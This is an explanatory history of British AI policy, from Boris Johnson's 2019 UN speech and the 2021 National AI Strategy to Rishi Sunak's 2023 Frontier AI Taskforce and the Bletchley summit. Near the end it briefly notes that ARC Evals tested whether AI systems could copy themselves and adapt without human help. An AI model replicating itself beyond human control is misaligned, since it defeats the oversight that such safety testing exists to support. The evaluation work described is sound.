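# From Boris Johnson's AI policy to Rishi Sunak's Frontier AI Taskforce and the Bletchley Park summit

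## What did Boris Johnson say about AI in 2019, and what followed?

Three Conservative prime ministers set British policy on artificial intelligence (AI) between 2019 and 2023: Boris Johnson from July 2019 to September 2022, Liz Truss for seven weeks that autumn, and then Rishi Sunak. In September 2019, in his first speech to the United Nations as prime minister, Johnson warned about new technology and invited the world to a summit in London. In 2023 Sunak's government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce and held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. Whether Johnson's speech foreshadowed that summit depends first on what he said and what became of his invitation.

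Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that could do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. A foundation model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of data that can serve many purposes, such as the model behind the chatbot ChatGPT. Frontier AI is the British government's 2023 term for the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, used the term at the UN in September 2023 when he spoke about the coming summit, according to UN News' *World must pass 'AI stress test', UK Deputy PM says, announcing summit* (2023).

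### The AI bodies Johnson inherited

Theresa May, Johnson's predecessor, had already made AI a government priority. In *The Role of Emerging Technology in Transforming Government in the UK*, Clement-Jones (2020) recalled that she presented Britain as a future world leader in AI at the 2018 World Economic Forum in Davos. Lord Clement-Jones chaired the House of Lords committee on AI, which reported in April 2018. In its reply that year, the UK Government cited its Industrial Strategy, which treated AI and data as one of four "Grand Challenges", and an AI Sector Deal meant to attract investment and build skills and infrastructure.

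Three institutions date from this period. The Office for AI, which DCMS's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021) describes as a joint unit of the digital and business departments, coordinated policy across Whitehall. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) advised government and regulators on the use of data and AI. The AI Council was a committee of independent members from business, the public sector and universities, whose job was to support the growth and adoption of AI. The council was barely running when Johnson took office. It held its first formal meeting on 9 September 2019, fifteen days before the UN speech, according to a science minister's letter to the Lords (Solloway, 2020).

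The same letter shows that these bodies understood risk as the harm that systems already in use, or close to it, might do through bias or opacity. The Lords had asked what the government was doing to make developers aware of the dangers of AI. Amanda Solloway, the minister, cited a guide to AI ethics and safety by the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science, and draft guidance on explaining automated decisions to the people they affect. The CDEI's first two formal reports dealt with online targeting and algorithmic bias.

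In February 2021 the government was still deciding what the CDEI should do in future, according to its *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). It was also still considering the AI Council's advice to write a national AI strategy, which it published that September.

### The speech of 24 September 2019

In *PM speech to the UN General Assembly*, Johnson (2019) began by setting aside the usual subjects of a British prime minister at the UN, such as shipping in the Gulf and peace in the Middle East, to discuss what he called a gathering force that was reshaping every country. He soon argued, in the passage that sounds most like later worries about AI, that print, the steam engine, aviation and the atomic age gave humanity new tools that it remained in control of, but that this was "not necessarily the case in the digital age".

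The examples that follow the line show that Johnson was warning about people losing control of information about themselves to companies and states, although read alone it could pass for a warning about machines that escape human control. He first said that people can keep secrets from their doctor but struggle to conceal their thoughts from Google. He then described smart-city sensors that might keep every citizen under constant watch, and a future Alexa (Amazon's voice assistant) that only pretends to take orders. Household devices, he said, would transcribe their owners' habits into a "giant dark thundercloud" of data that might burst at any time.

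Johnson next called data "the crude oil of the modern economy" and said nobody knew who should own it or decide how to use it. He asked whether machines alone should decide who gets a mortgage, insurance or surgery, and how a person could plead extenuating circumstances with a computer. He also wondered whether someone might have programmed the machines to fool or cheat us. He then discussed "digital authoritarianism", the use of technology by governments to watch and censor their people, and said some countries already censored private messages in real time.

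After all this, he mentioned AI by name for the only time in the speech, asking whether it would mean robots that wash and care for the old or "pink eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race", a reference to the killer robots of the *Terminator* films. He then treated synthetic biology (regenerated livers or "terrifying limbless chickens") and nanotechnology (tiny robots replicating inside our cells) in the same way. In a speech of roughly 2,000 words, surveillance and the ownership of data take up nearly 400, decisions by algorithm about 100, and the question about AI, including its helpful robots, 28.

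Johnson went on from these pairs to argue against fear of technology. He retold the myth of Prometheus, whom Zeus punished for bringing fire to mankind, as an example of the old human habit of cursing inventors. He said people in 1829 had feared that the body could not withstand the speed of Stephenson's *Rocket*, an early steam locomotive, and that opponents of vaccination were now putting their own children at risk. "I totally reject this anti-scientific pessimism," he said. He then spent about 300 words on good news, including cochlear implants, mobile banking in Africa and a 3D-printed rocket engine. His mention of terminators is hard to read as a considered forecast, because he went on to class fear of technology with superstition.

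Johnson proposed a remedy that fits the body of the speech well. He said academic committees, company boardrooms and industry standards groups were writing "the rulebooks of the future", and so making ethical choices about what technology would allow. He wanted democracies to speak up in the standards bodies, insist that those choices be transparent, and ensure that designers built freedom, openness and pluralism into new technology from the outset. Above all, he wanted countries to agree on a common set of global principles. His benchmark was the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, particularly its guarantees of privacy and free expression. He asked for a balance between innovation and regulation, but proposed no testing of AI systems and no limit on developing them. Privacy standards could help with household devices that spy on their owners, but they would do little to stop a machine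 from culling the human race, and Johnson did not claim they would.

### How the speech went down

Johnson spoke on a day when he was unlikely to get a serious hearing. That morning the Supreme Court had ruled that his suspension ("prorogation") of Parliament was unlawful, and opposition politicians were calling on him to resign. According to ITV News' *A curious end to a strange day*, he began speaking at nearly 10 p.m., two hours late because earlier speakers had overrun. Dawn's *Limbless chickens, killer robots* (2019) reported that he spoke for about twenty minutes to a largely deserted hall and drew both laughs and baffled looks. The Associated Press called the speech a "caffeinated screed" and reported that he was flying home within the hour. CNN (2019) found it "at times rambling". The technology press mostly mocked it. Gizmodo called it "bizarre", and Tangermann, in *5 Insane Quotes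 From Boris Johnson's Bizarre UN Speech About Tech*, wondered whether the prime minister had watched too much *Black Mirror*.

Journalists also disagreed about the subject of the speech. CNN emphasised censorship and surveillance, which was closer to the official text than reports that focused on AI. UN News' *UK's Johnson warns of dystopian digital future* said the speech dealt mainly with "the looming threat of artificial intelligence run amok", and ITV News quoted the thundercloud as a description of AI, although in the official text it is made of data. The mistake is understandable because the terminators were the most quotable part of the speech, but people who know it only from such reports will think it had far more to do with AI than it did.

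### The summit that did not meet in 2020

Near the end of his speech, Johnson invited his listeners to London the following year, where he hoped to assemble "the broadest possible coalition" behind the work on principles. Computer Weekly's *PM invites global leaders to discuss ethics in tech* presented agreeing those principles as the purpose of the event. ITPro's *Boris Johnson summons world leaders for tech summit* called the details "thin", and the government had not answered the magazine's request for more by the time it published.

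Members of Parliament did not learn much either. Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport* shows that the digital department ran out of time to answer a question about its plans before Parliament's next prorogation. Oliver Dowden, then a minister in the Cabinet Office, answered the same question on 21 October in *Technology*, a written answer (Dowden, 2019). He said that planning for the 2020 summit was "ongoing", that the government would seek participants from universities, industry and civil society, and that details would follow. Dowden, who spoke at the UN four years later, did not mention AI in this answer.

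In January 2020 the Digital Secretary, Nicky Morgan, gave a long speech on the government's plans for technology, *Baroness Morgan speaking on how we can make technology work for everyone*. She set out five principles and talked a good deal about global leadership, but did not mention a London summit. When the Lords followed up their committee's recommendations, they asked whether the government planned a global summit in London, with other nations, industry and civil society, to agree a framework for ethical AI. Solloway replied in August 2020 by pointing to London Tech Week, an annual event open to anyone, which Covid had delayed from the spring to September. She added that Britain had signed up to the AI principles of the G20 and of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

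That was effectively a no. The summit did not take place that year, and there appears to be no official statement cancelling or postponing it. The pandemic is very probably the reason, though Solloway cited it only for the delay to London Tech Week. The pandemic does not explain Morgan's silence in January, two months before Britain's first lockdown.

### The Future Tech Forum of 2021

In April 2021, after a meeting of G7 digital ministers, the trade association techUK reported that Britain would host a "Future Tech Forum" in September, a candidate for the missing summit. Britain held the rotating presidency of the G7, a group of large democracies, that year. The UK G7 Presidency (2021) listed the Forum as a milestone alongside the leaders' summit in June. At that summit, the leaders welcomed the Forum as an initiative of the presidency, in a text reproduced in Boston Global Forum's *From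 G7 Summit Cornwall 2021* (2021). Covid delayed the Forum until 29 and 30 November, when it met at London's Science Museum.

Nadine Dorries, by then Digital Secretary, told delegates on the opening morning of the Future Tech Forum that this was Johnson's summit, a year late. Her speech, *Future Tech Forum*, referred to what the prime minister had said "when he announced this summit" at the UN in 2019, and borrowed his phrase about the broadest possible coalition. But the UK Government's *Future Tech Forum Chair's Report* presents the event as a commitment of the G7 presidency, and Dorries's foreword to it doesn't mention the UN speech. Amanda Milling, a Foreign Office minister, also tied the Forum to the presidency when she gave evidence to MPs in March 2022 (Foreign Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2022).

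The two accounts are compatible. Dorries, speaking for the host, explicitly linked the Forum to Johnson's promise, so that claim has official backing. The government most likely needed events for its G7 presidency and used one to keep the outstanding promise. But the Forum was smaller than the event Johnson had proposed. He had addressed his invitation to the entire General Assembly, while the Forum was by invitation only. The chair's statement, the UK Government's *Future Tech Forum* (2021), counts representatives of "over 20 like-minded democratic countries". That description excludes China and Russia, whose agreement any truly global principles would need.

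The organiser told the trade magazine Conference News that about 200 people took part each day (*DCMS*). Dorries welcomed representatives from South Korea, Kenya, Finland, the United States and Singapore, and the opening session on technology and democracy featured Anders Fogh Rasmussen, the former head of NATO, and a vice president of Microsoft. Her City A.M. article for the opening day, *The two faces of tech*, described other planned sessions. Google and Fujitsu were to discuss how technology could help reach net zero emissions, Microsoft and the World Health Organisation were to discuss health data, and LEGO, the charity Glitch and Australia's online safety regulator were to discuss the design of safer toys and products.

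Participants discussed AI often, but said almost nothing about AI safety in the sense the term later had at Bletchley. According to the UK Government's report, one session examined how AI could help with diagnosis and hospital administration, and others covered its use in climate modelling and in timing the charging of electric cars. Participants wanted developers to train models on large and varied data, so that the models would work for everyone and not spread bias. A case study described a standard, then in development, for openness about the algorithms that public bodies use. The report contains nothing about AGI or systems that people might fail to control.

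The one exception came from Dorries, who told delegates on the opening morning that almost all experts expected machines "more intelligent than humans" within the century. This claim went much further than anything in Johnson's speech, but she did not develop it. She next said that governments were racing to write rules for the digital age, then listed the dangers of misinformation, online abuse, repression by authoritarian states and unfair competition.

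The Forum produced no treaty, declaration or common set of global principles. In a statement on 3 December 2021, the chair promised a report and a search for areas where like-minded governments could work together, and raised the possibility of further meetings to establish "an enduring dialogue". The report came out on 8 June 2022, three months before Johnson left office, and ends with a list of open questions, such as whether existing models of governance can cope with future technology. The UK Government called the Forum "inaugural" on its page for the *Future Tech Forum Chair's report* (2022), but said in the report itself that it had designed the Forum as "a one-off event" and would continue the discussion through the OECD.

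## What did Johnson's government do about AI risk?

Two months before the Future Tech Forum met, Johnson's government published a strategy saying it took the long-term risk from AGI seriously, but the Forum's report does not mention AGI. The strategy is the best evidence that his government recognised the danger, though the evidence that it then acted is much weaker.

### The Integrated Review and "Future Proof"

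The record begins in March 2021, a year into the pandemic, when the government published the Integrated Review, its plan for security, defence, development and foreign policy, as *Global Britain in a Competitive Age* (UK Government, 2021). In the chapter on resilience, the government committed to preparing for the full range of risks facing the country, "including low-probability, catastrophic-impact events". It promised a national resilience strategy and new teams to watch for important developments in science and technology. It was also reviewing how it compiled the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified list of the most serious risks to Britain.

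The government did not connect the phrase about catastrophic events to AI. The examples listed with it are climate change, cyber security and organised crime, and the long-term challenges that the government said could "threaten the future of humanity" were climate change and biodiversity loss. It treated AI mostly as a matter of international competition. A case study on AI covers talent, investment and research, briefly mentions ethics, and ends on the need to stay "ahead of growing international competition". Johnson's foreword set the aim of making Britain a "Science and Tech Superpower" by 2030. The review's concerns about harm from technology are close to those in his UN speech: disinformation, surveillance, privacy and a struggle between "digital freedom" and "digital authoritarianism".

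Three months later, *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), a report from the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, welcomed the phrase, though it quoted it with "threats" in place of "events". It said the next step was to build extreme risks into resilience planning and the government's forthcoming AI strategy. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, had advised the Prime Minister's Office, and Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther had both worked in government departments. They defined extreme risks as global disasters, ranging from those that would kill about a tenth of humanity to those that would wipe it out or permanently destroy its potential.

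Their chapter on AI covers deliberate misuse, accidents in systems such as driverless cars, and the gradual concentration of power in a few companies and states. They also discussed AGI, writing that human-level AI that did not share human objectives would be an extreme risk in itself. They cited a survey of scientists whose median estimate for the arrival of human-level AI was 2040. They called the Integrated Review "surprisingly light on AI" and rated the government's attention to the subject amber, meaning some focus but not much. They complained that policymakers often talked about bias and transparency but spent very little on the other dangers that worried AI safety researchers.

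Their proposals were cheap by government standards: £600,000 a year to track progress in AI, £1.5 million a year to bring technical experts into government, and £35 million a year to give researchers free computing power for AI safety and other socially useful work. They also wanted Britain to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

### AGI in the National AI Strategy

The government published its ten-year plan for AI, the *National AI Strategy* (UK Government, 2021), on 22 September 2021. In a foreword about growth, Dorries and the Business Secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, promised "the most pro-innovation regulatory environment in the world" and hoped AI would help with problems such as climate change, but they mentioned no danger from AI itself. Dorries (2021) gave the Commons the same account that day in her *2021 Statement on the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*,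 listing the strategy's three pillars: investment, the spread of AI through the economy, and regulation that would encourage innovation while protecting the public. The strategy also discussed AGI, but neither the foreword nor the statement mentioned this.

The first of the two passages, headed "The longer term", opens with a warning against prediction, because the promised breakthroughs in AI had always remained "about 20 years away" since the 1950s. The government added that AGI might seem like science fiction, but that concern about AI safety and about systems that do not share human aims was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". The page links to a 2016 article in *MIT Technology Review* on existential risk from AI.

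The government's "first focus" was on the economic and social effects of systems that already existed. However, it took "the firm stance" that it was critical to watch how the technology developed, to take the possibility of AGI seriously, and to steer AI in a "peaceful, human-aligned direction". It added that AI could change the world as much as the car or the internet had, long before any system "wakes up". It also said it had a responsibility to consider both the extreme risks of AGI and the ways people could already use AI for war or repression.

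The second passage comes at the end of the chapter on governance, under the heading "AI risk, safety, and long-term development". The government first said it took "seriously" the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI and the unforeseeable changes this would bring to Britain and the world. It then listed more immediate problems, including deepfakes, disinformation from authoritarian states and attacks on infrastructure. It said it must protect the country from people who misuse AI and from "risks inherent in unsafe future versions of the technology itself". In 2019 Johnson had mentioned the danger from the technology itself only in his line about terminators.

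The strategy committed the Office for AI to coordinating work across government to "accurately assess long term AI safety and risks", which would include evaluating the government's technical expertise and the value of research infrastructure. It also committed the government to working with national security officials, defence officials and leading researchers to "understand how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". According to a summary table at the front of the strategy, the government had six months, until about March 2022, to set up "horizon scanning functions" (teams that look out for future developments) to raise its awareness of AI safety. The work on catastrophic risks was listed under the next twelve months "and beyond", with no firm deadline.

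Both commitments are promises to find things out. The government did not promise to test AI systems, restrict them or fund research on making them safe, though it did expect an existing research programme's work on AI theory to "support safety". The section names no budget or new body. In September 2021 the government had left the details of all its actions to a plan due later that year, so these omissions were not damning, but they meant that the effect of the commitments depended on what officials did next.

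The passages still went further than some of the people most worried about AI had expected. Many members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, regard AI as a grave threat. In a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, *UK's new 10 year National AI Strategy released today*, commenters welcomed the explicit mention of AGI safety and catastrophic risk. One was impressed by the quality of the outside advice the government had "clearly received".

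Some in the movement have claimed that "Future Proof" was part of that advice and that it influenced policy "at the highest levels", citing the section on AGI. The government's plans did resemble the think tank's proposals. The think tank had asked the government to track AI progress, hire technical experts and provide computing power for research. Three months later the government promised a "more precise and timely approach to monitoring progress on AI" and an evaluation of its expertise and of research infrastructure. Ord and colleagues had also named the AI strategy as a target, and Ord at least had relevant contacts.

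This evidence is circumstantial. The government credited the AI Council with a "central role" in gathering evidence for the strategy, through a roadmap of 16 recommendations and a survey it ran with the Alan Turing Institute. Advisers in Downing Street were also hearing warnings directly from AI researchers, so the officials who drafted the section could have met the same ideas elsewhere. "Future Proof" probably helped shape the section on AGI, since the overlap is unlikely to be chance. But the claim of influence at the highest levels goes too far, because Kwarteng and Dorries didn't mention the subject in their foreword, and the government adopted the think tank's topics but not the funding it proposed.

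### What became of the two commitments

The government published its detailed plan, the AI Action Plan, on 18 July 2022, after Johnson had announced his resignation. This was ten months after the strategy, rather than by the end of 2021. The plan appears under the strategy's own name, as the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2022). As the official progress report, it can be compared with the ten governance actions the government had listed in September 2021.

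| Action promised in September 2021 | Progress reported in July 2022 |
|---|---|
| White paper on regulating AI, due in early 2022 | A preliminary policy paper; white paper now due towards the end of 2022 |
| Roadmap for AI assurance (independent checks that systems can be trusted) | Roadmap complete |
| Pilot of an AI Standards Hub | Pilot announced, with the Alan Turing Institute in charge |
| Help to shape international rules | Work in the OECD, UNESCO and other bodies; £1 million for the Global Partnership on AI |
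| Research on trustworthy and transparent AI | A related £8.5 million programme on AI ethics and regulation |
| Ministry of Defence's approach to using AI | Policy statement complete |
| Government standard for openness about algorithms | Standard complete, first pilots finished |
| New guidance on AI ethics and safety in the public sector | No mention |
| Assessment of long-term AI safety and risks | No mention |
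| Work on anticipating and preventing catastrophic risks | No mention |

The plan contains nothing about AGI, catastrophic risk or long-term AI safety. It uses the word "safety" in connection with driverless vehicles, medical devices and the armed forces. It also does not report on the horizon scanning for AI safety that the government had meant to set up by the spring.

An omission from a progress report does not prove that officials did nothing. The government also left out the new guidance for the public sector, which had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, so it may have skipped whatever was unfinished. Work with the security services might have been secret, but the plan includes other work by the armed forces and by GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The Office for AI was also responsible for the assessment of long-term risk, and it had good reason to publicise any progress.

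The government may have carried out one part of the first commitment under another name. The strategy had mentioned the value of research infrastructure. By July 2022 the digital department had launched a review of Britain's future computing needs, and the Alan Turing Institute had led a study of the infrastructure AI research required. The government reported both under the heading of giving innovators access to data and computing power. This work was useful, and safety researchers need computers too, but it fell far short of assessing the danger of AGI.

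### The regulation paper and "hypothetical" risks

On the same day, the government published its preliminary paper on regulation, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), in which Dorries called for rules that were "proportionate, light-touch and forward-looking". In a written statement to the Commons, recorded in Hansard's *AI* (2022), the government said it aimed to keep Britain "a place where AI companies can innovate, grow, and flourish".

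The department proposed to regulate the uses of AI and leave the technology itself alone. There would be no AI regulator. Existing ones, such as those for data protection, medicines and communications, would each deal with AI in their own field, guided by six general principles:

- AI should be safe to use.
- It should be secure and work as its designers intend.
- It should be suitably transparent and explainable.
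- Its developers and users should take fairness into account.
- An identifiable person or company should be responsible for it.
- People should have a way to contest its decisions.

The principles would not be legally binding, at least at first. The department saw no need for legislation "at this stage" but did not rule it out, and it wanted regulators to try guidance and voluntary measures before anything stricter.

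The department had sensible reasons for this approach. The same technique might be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, and a medicines regulator knows more about hospitals than a central AI office would. The department also thought the relatively fixed definition of AI in the law the European Union proposed in 2021 could hold back innovation, and it feared that any fixed list of risks would soon go out of date.

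The department also told regulators to focus on "high risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks", and on applications that posed "real, identifiable, unacceptable levels of risk". It did not define "hypothetical". In context, the instruction was meant to spare businesses needless rules and was not written with AGI in mind. But in 2022, losing control of a future AGI was a hypothetical risk by any ordinary meaning of the word, so a regulator who followed the instruction would have ignored that risk.

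This does not formally contradict the strategy, in which the government had assigned long-term risk to the Office for AI and the security services, not to regulators. That division of labour would have worked only if central government did its share, and the Action Plan published the same day reported no such work.

The design had a deeper weakness with general-purpose AI. The department defended its reliance on separate regulators partly by arguing that it was "unlikely that new risks will develop in a consistent way" across the whole economy. That argument is reasonable for a tool built to read medical scans, but much less so for a single large model used in hundreds of products. A flaw in the model would appear in all of them at once, and no sector's regulator would be responsible for the model.

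The department knew such models existed. It named GPT-3, made by the American company OpenAI, and models from Google and DeepMind. It also described an imaginary start-up that used a large language model (a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce text) to give legal, financial and perhaps medical advice. In this example, uncertainty about the rules put the start-up off investing. The department listed breaches of privacy, harmful content and bias among the regulatory issues that language models raised. These were all real risks, but not the kind that the government had said it took seriously ten months earlier.

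One sentence near the end does address long-term risk. The department said it would need to consider how to create "an effective and holistic horizon scanning function" for both immediate and long-term risks. This function was for the regulatory system, so it may not be the one the strategy had promised within six months. If an earlier one existed, the department gave no sign of building on it. The department asked for comments by 26 September 2022, nearly three weeks after Johnson left office, and the white paper did not appear until March 2023, under Sunak.

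### What the insiders said

Two people who worked in Downing Street under Johnson have said that he and his government neglected AI risk. Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser until November 2020, wrote in June 2021 that AGI would get no serious focus in No 10 while Johnson was there. By then Cummings had been out of No 10 for seven months and was publicly attacking Johnson on many issues, so his claim alone is weak evidence.

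James Phillips, a former No 10 adviser, said in May 2023 that nothing had been done for three to four years. In *Mind games*, a *Spectator* article that October, Phillips (2023) described himself as one of the "weirdos and misfits" Cummings had sought for Downing Street. He wrote that his team often spoke to researchers at AI companies and "grew increasingly concerned" by what it heard. The researchers thought they were much closer to superintelligent AI than public discussion suggested, and some were frightened because they did not know how to control it.

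Phillips was in a position to know what his own team heard. By his account, the warnings had reached people who worked in No 10, which makes ignorance a poor excuse for it. But he was no longer a neutral observer when he gave that account. In June 2023 he and his colleagues set out proposals on AI in *A New National Purpose*, a report for the former prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023). A story of earlier neglect helped his case for action. His account also doesn't independently confirm what Cummings wrote, because Cummings had recruited him.

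The strategy, published three months after Cummings wrote, does not contradict him, because he was talking about attention in No 10 and the strategy came from the Office for AI, outside No 10. Officials there could write two careful passages on AGI without the prime minister taking any interest in the subject. Near the end, the strategy describes Johnson's own aims for AI as his "global science superpower ambitions".

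Phillips's "nothing" is too sweeping if it covers everything the government did about AI. The three to four years before May 2023 include most or all of Johnson's premiership, when his officials put the risk of non-aligned AGI into a national strategy. This was more than symbolic, because it gave the Office for AI a job to do. Officials also produced standards and guidance for AI already in use. But Phillips is probably close to right about action to prevent a catastrophe, because neither of the papers the government published in July 2022 describes any such action as completed.

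## Why did Rishi Sunak turn to frontier AI safety in 2023?

When Phillips complained in May 2023 that nothing had been done, Sunak had been prime minister for seven months and had largely kept to the AI policy he inherited. He changed course that spring. On 24 April his government presented a new AI taskforce as a way to build British capability and improve public services. By 12 June he was presenting it as a body for safety research.

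### The white paper of March 2023

On 29 March 2023, the UK government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), the white paper that Johnson's government had promised. It kept the approach of July 2022 but reduced the six principles to five, which would still have no legal force at first. Ministers expected that they would later require regulators to take account of the principles, unless the system worked without such a requirement. In her foreword, Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, warned that "rushing to legislate too early" could place undue burdens on businesses.

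The government now conceded that language models were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit, which was the main weakness of the July 2022 design. It planned a central team to watch for risks that fell between regulators, including "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence". It also suggested a possible legal duty to report models above a certain size, which officials could judge by the computing power used in training.

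Sunak's government had already listed the most extreme risks from AI before the events that supposedly alerted it to them. But it proposed only to monitor these risks. It thought specific regulatory action on foundation models would be "premature" because this might stifle innovation.

### How the Taskforce changed purpose

The government first mentioned a Foundation Model Taskforce in March, in an update to the Integrated Review. It announced its funding on 24 April in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*. The Taskforce would build "sovereign" capabilities, meaning Britain's own, and spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services. The first pilots were due within six months. Ministers hoped AI would speed up medical diagnosis and give teachers more time to teach.

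The April plan did address safety. The government wanted Britain to be "a global standard bearer for AI safety", and Donelan said the Taskforce would prioritise making the systems safe and reliable because people and businesses would not adopt technology they did not trust. Neither she nor Sunak mentioned any catastrophic danger.

A month later, on 24 May, Sunak met the heads of three leading AI companies, and their joint statement included both purposes (UK government, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI*, 2023). The company heads agreed to work with the Taskforce on using AI to improve public services. The statement added that the Taskforce would develop approaches to AI safety that would inform international ones.

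In a speech on 12 June, Sunak said the government had put £100 million into a taskforce for "cutting-edge safety research". The £100 million dated from April, when, as the New Statesman pointed out on 13 June, the emphasis had been "less on safety" and more on building models for economic growth. On 18 June, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* made safety research a key focus for the coming months and no longer mentioned the pilots in public services.

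Sunak's turn to frontier AI safety changed what he talked about, what the Taskforce did and what he asked of other countries, but not the government's policy on regulation. The New Statesman observed that the government had proposed no new rules and was still pursuing a light-touch approach to attract AI companies.

### What changed Sunak's mind?

Sunak would probably not have turned to frontier AI safety without ChatGPT. OpenAI released it in November 2022, a few weeks after he took office, and it had 100 million monthly users by early 2023, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). But ChatGPT had already been out for four months when the government published its white paper, so it cannot explain the timing of the turn.

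The April announcement also shows no sign of influence from the open letter calling for a pause. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published the letter at about the same time as the white paper and asked AI companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, cited it in the Commons when he argued that companies should have to show their systems were safe.

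The warnings became harder to dismiss that spring. Geoffrey Hinton, a British pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, resigned from Google to speak freely about the risks. On 18 May, in the week of a G7 summit in Japan, Sunak promised "guardrails" and said regulation would have to evolve with the technology. LBC's *‘Guardrails’ will be put in place to regulate growth of AI* (2023) mentioned threats to jobs and from disinformation. The G7 leaders agreed that AI safety would increasingly be an international endeavour, according to the joint statement of 24 May, and this gave Sunak an opening for British diplomacy.

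On 24 May, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to the Inquirer's *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023). They discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The Guardian reported that this was the first time No 10 had acknowledged an "existential" risk from AI. That may be true of the prime minister's office, but the government had already promised work on catastrophic risks in its 2021 strategy and had used the word "existential" in its white paper eight weeks before the meeting.

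Six days after the meeting, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and all three of Sunak's guests signed it. In *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, Hayward (2023) contrasted the warning with the government's reluctance to make its rules legally binding. In *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, Sanchez Graells (2023) wrote that such claims seemed to have "jolted" Sunak into action. The statement may well have added to the pressure in June, but it came too late to start the change.

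The meeting is the most likely immediate cause. Ritchie and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 press account, say the three executives told Sunak that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. About two weeks later, during a visit to Washington, Sunak agreed with President Joe Biden that Britain would host one. None of the other events has a comparable record of someone suggesting an idea to Sunak that he then took up.

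The Downing Street meeting with the three executives probably gave the prime minister's backing to work that some officials had begun a month earlier. Between April and September, the Government Office for Science (2023), which advises ministers, consulted experts on the risks of frontier AI. Donelan's department also hired Nitarshan Rajkumar in April, after he paused his doctorate to join. Hogarth later said Rajkumar had "materially influenced" what Britain did on AI safety.

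Sunak also had economic and diplomatic reasons to act. Growth was weak, and he hoped technology would help. In June he said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation", and in October he argued that leadership in safe AI would bring jobs and investment. He could present safety as part of his existing growth policy, which made it easier to take up.

Some critics thought Sunak was mainly looking after his own future. The New World's *Here's why Rishi Sunak is REALLY talking about the dangers of AI*, an opinion piece from the week before the summit, predicted that he would lose the next election and take a job in Silicon Valley. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Gill viewed the results more favourably but thought the effort put into the event suggested a prime minister "with one eye on his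 legacy". Gill doubted that many voters would notice the summit.

Sunak later became a paid adviser to Anthropic. In its *Business Appointment Application* (2025), ACOBA, the committee that vets former ministers' jobs, called him "the driving force" behind the summit. It found no suggestion that he had made decisions in office in the hope of getting the role, and said nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward. His only recorded meeting with the company outside large events was the one on 24 May, and he said he would give the pay to a charity that he and his wife had founded. A wish to be remembered probably helps explain why he put so much effort into a summit, but it does not explain the timing, because he could have sought a legacy in AI from his first day in office. He could also have wanted a legacy and believed the warnings.

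### The Taskforce under Ian Hogarth

The government's choice of Ian Hogarth as chair showed how far the Taskforce had moved from its April purpose. Hogarth was a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. According to Ritchie and colleagues, he had also signed the letter calling for a pause and had written about the race to build AGI that "we are not powerless to slow down". He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models.

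Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the Technology Secretary, and the government gave him wide freedom to make decisions quickly, as it had with the Vaccine Taskforce. The Frontier AI Taskforce remained part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, under the usual Treasury controls. This arrangement let Hogarth reach ministers and act quickly, but it gave him no legal power over AI companies. He depended on their goodwill for access to their models, and companies had promised the Taskforce early or priority access.

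On 7 September the government renamed the Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) gave its mission as building a research team "that can evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". Ian Hogarth, its chair, warned that a system that writes software nearly as well as people could make cyberattacks worse, and that one that models biology better could help someone make a biological weapon. He wanted a neutral party to test for such abilities, so that companies would not be "marking their own homework".

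Ian Hogarth, the Taskforce's chair, found just one frontier AI researcher in the department when he arrived in June. Eleven weeks later he had a team with more than 50 years of combined experience, including people from DeepMind and Microsoft. Combined experience is a flattering measure, since a few senior researchers could account for most of the years, but the recruits were still impressive for a new government unit competing with AI companies for staff. Yarin Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford, became research director. Ollie Ilott, a senior official from Sunak's private office, ran the Taskforce day to day.

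The advisory board combined AI research with national security. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, sat with Paul Christiano, a researcher on how to make AI follow human intentions, and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ. Outside groups took on much of the early technical work:

- ARC Evals, a non-profit, had tested whether AI systems could copy themselves and adapt without human help, and would help assess risks just beyond the current frontier.
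- Trail of Bits, a security company, would study how frontier AI might affect cyberattacks.
- The Collective Intelligence Project would help design tests of the effects of AI on society.
- The Center for AI Safety, which had published the statement on extinction, would help the Taskforce work with other scientists.

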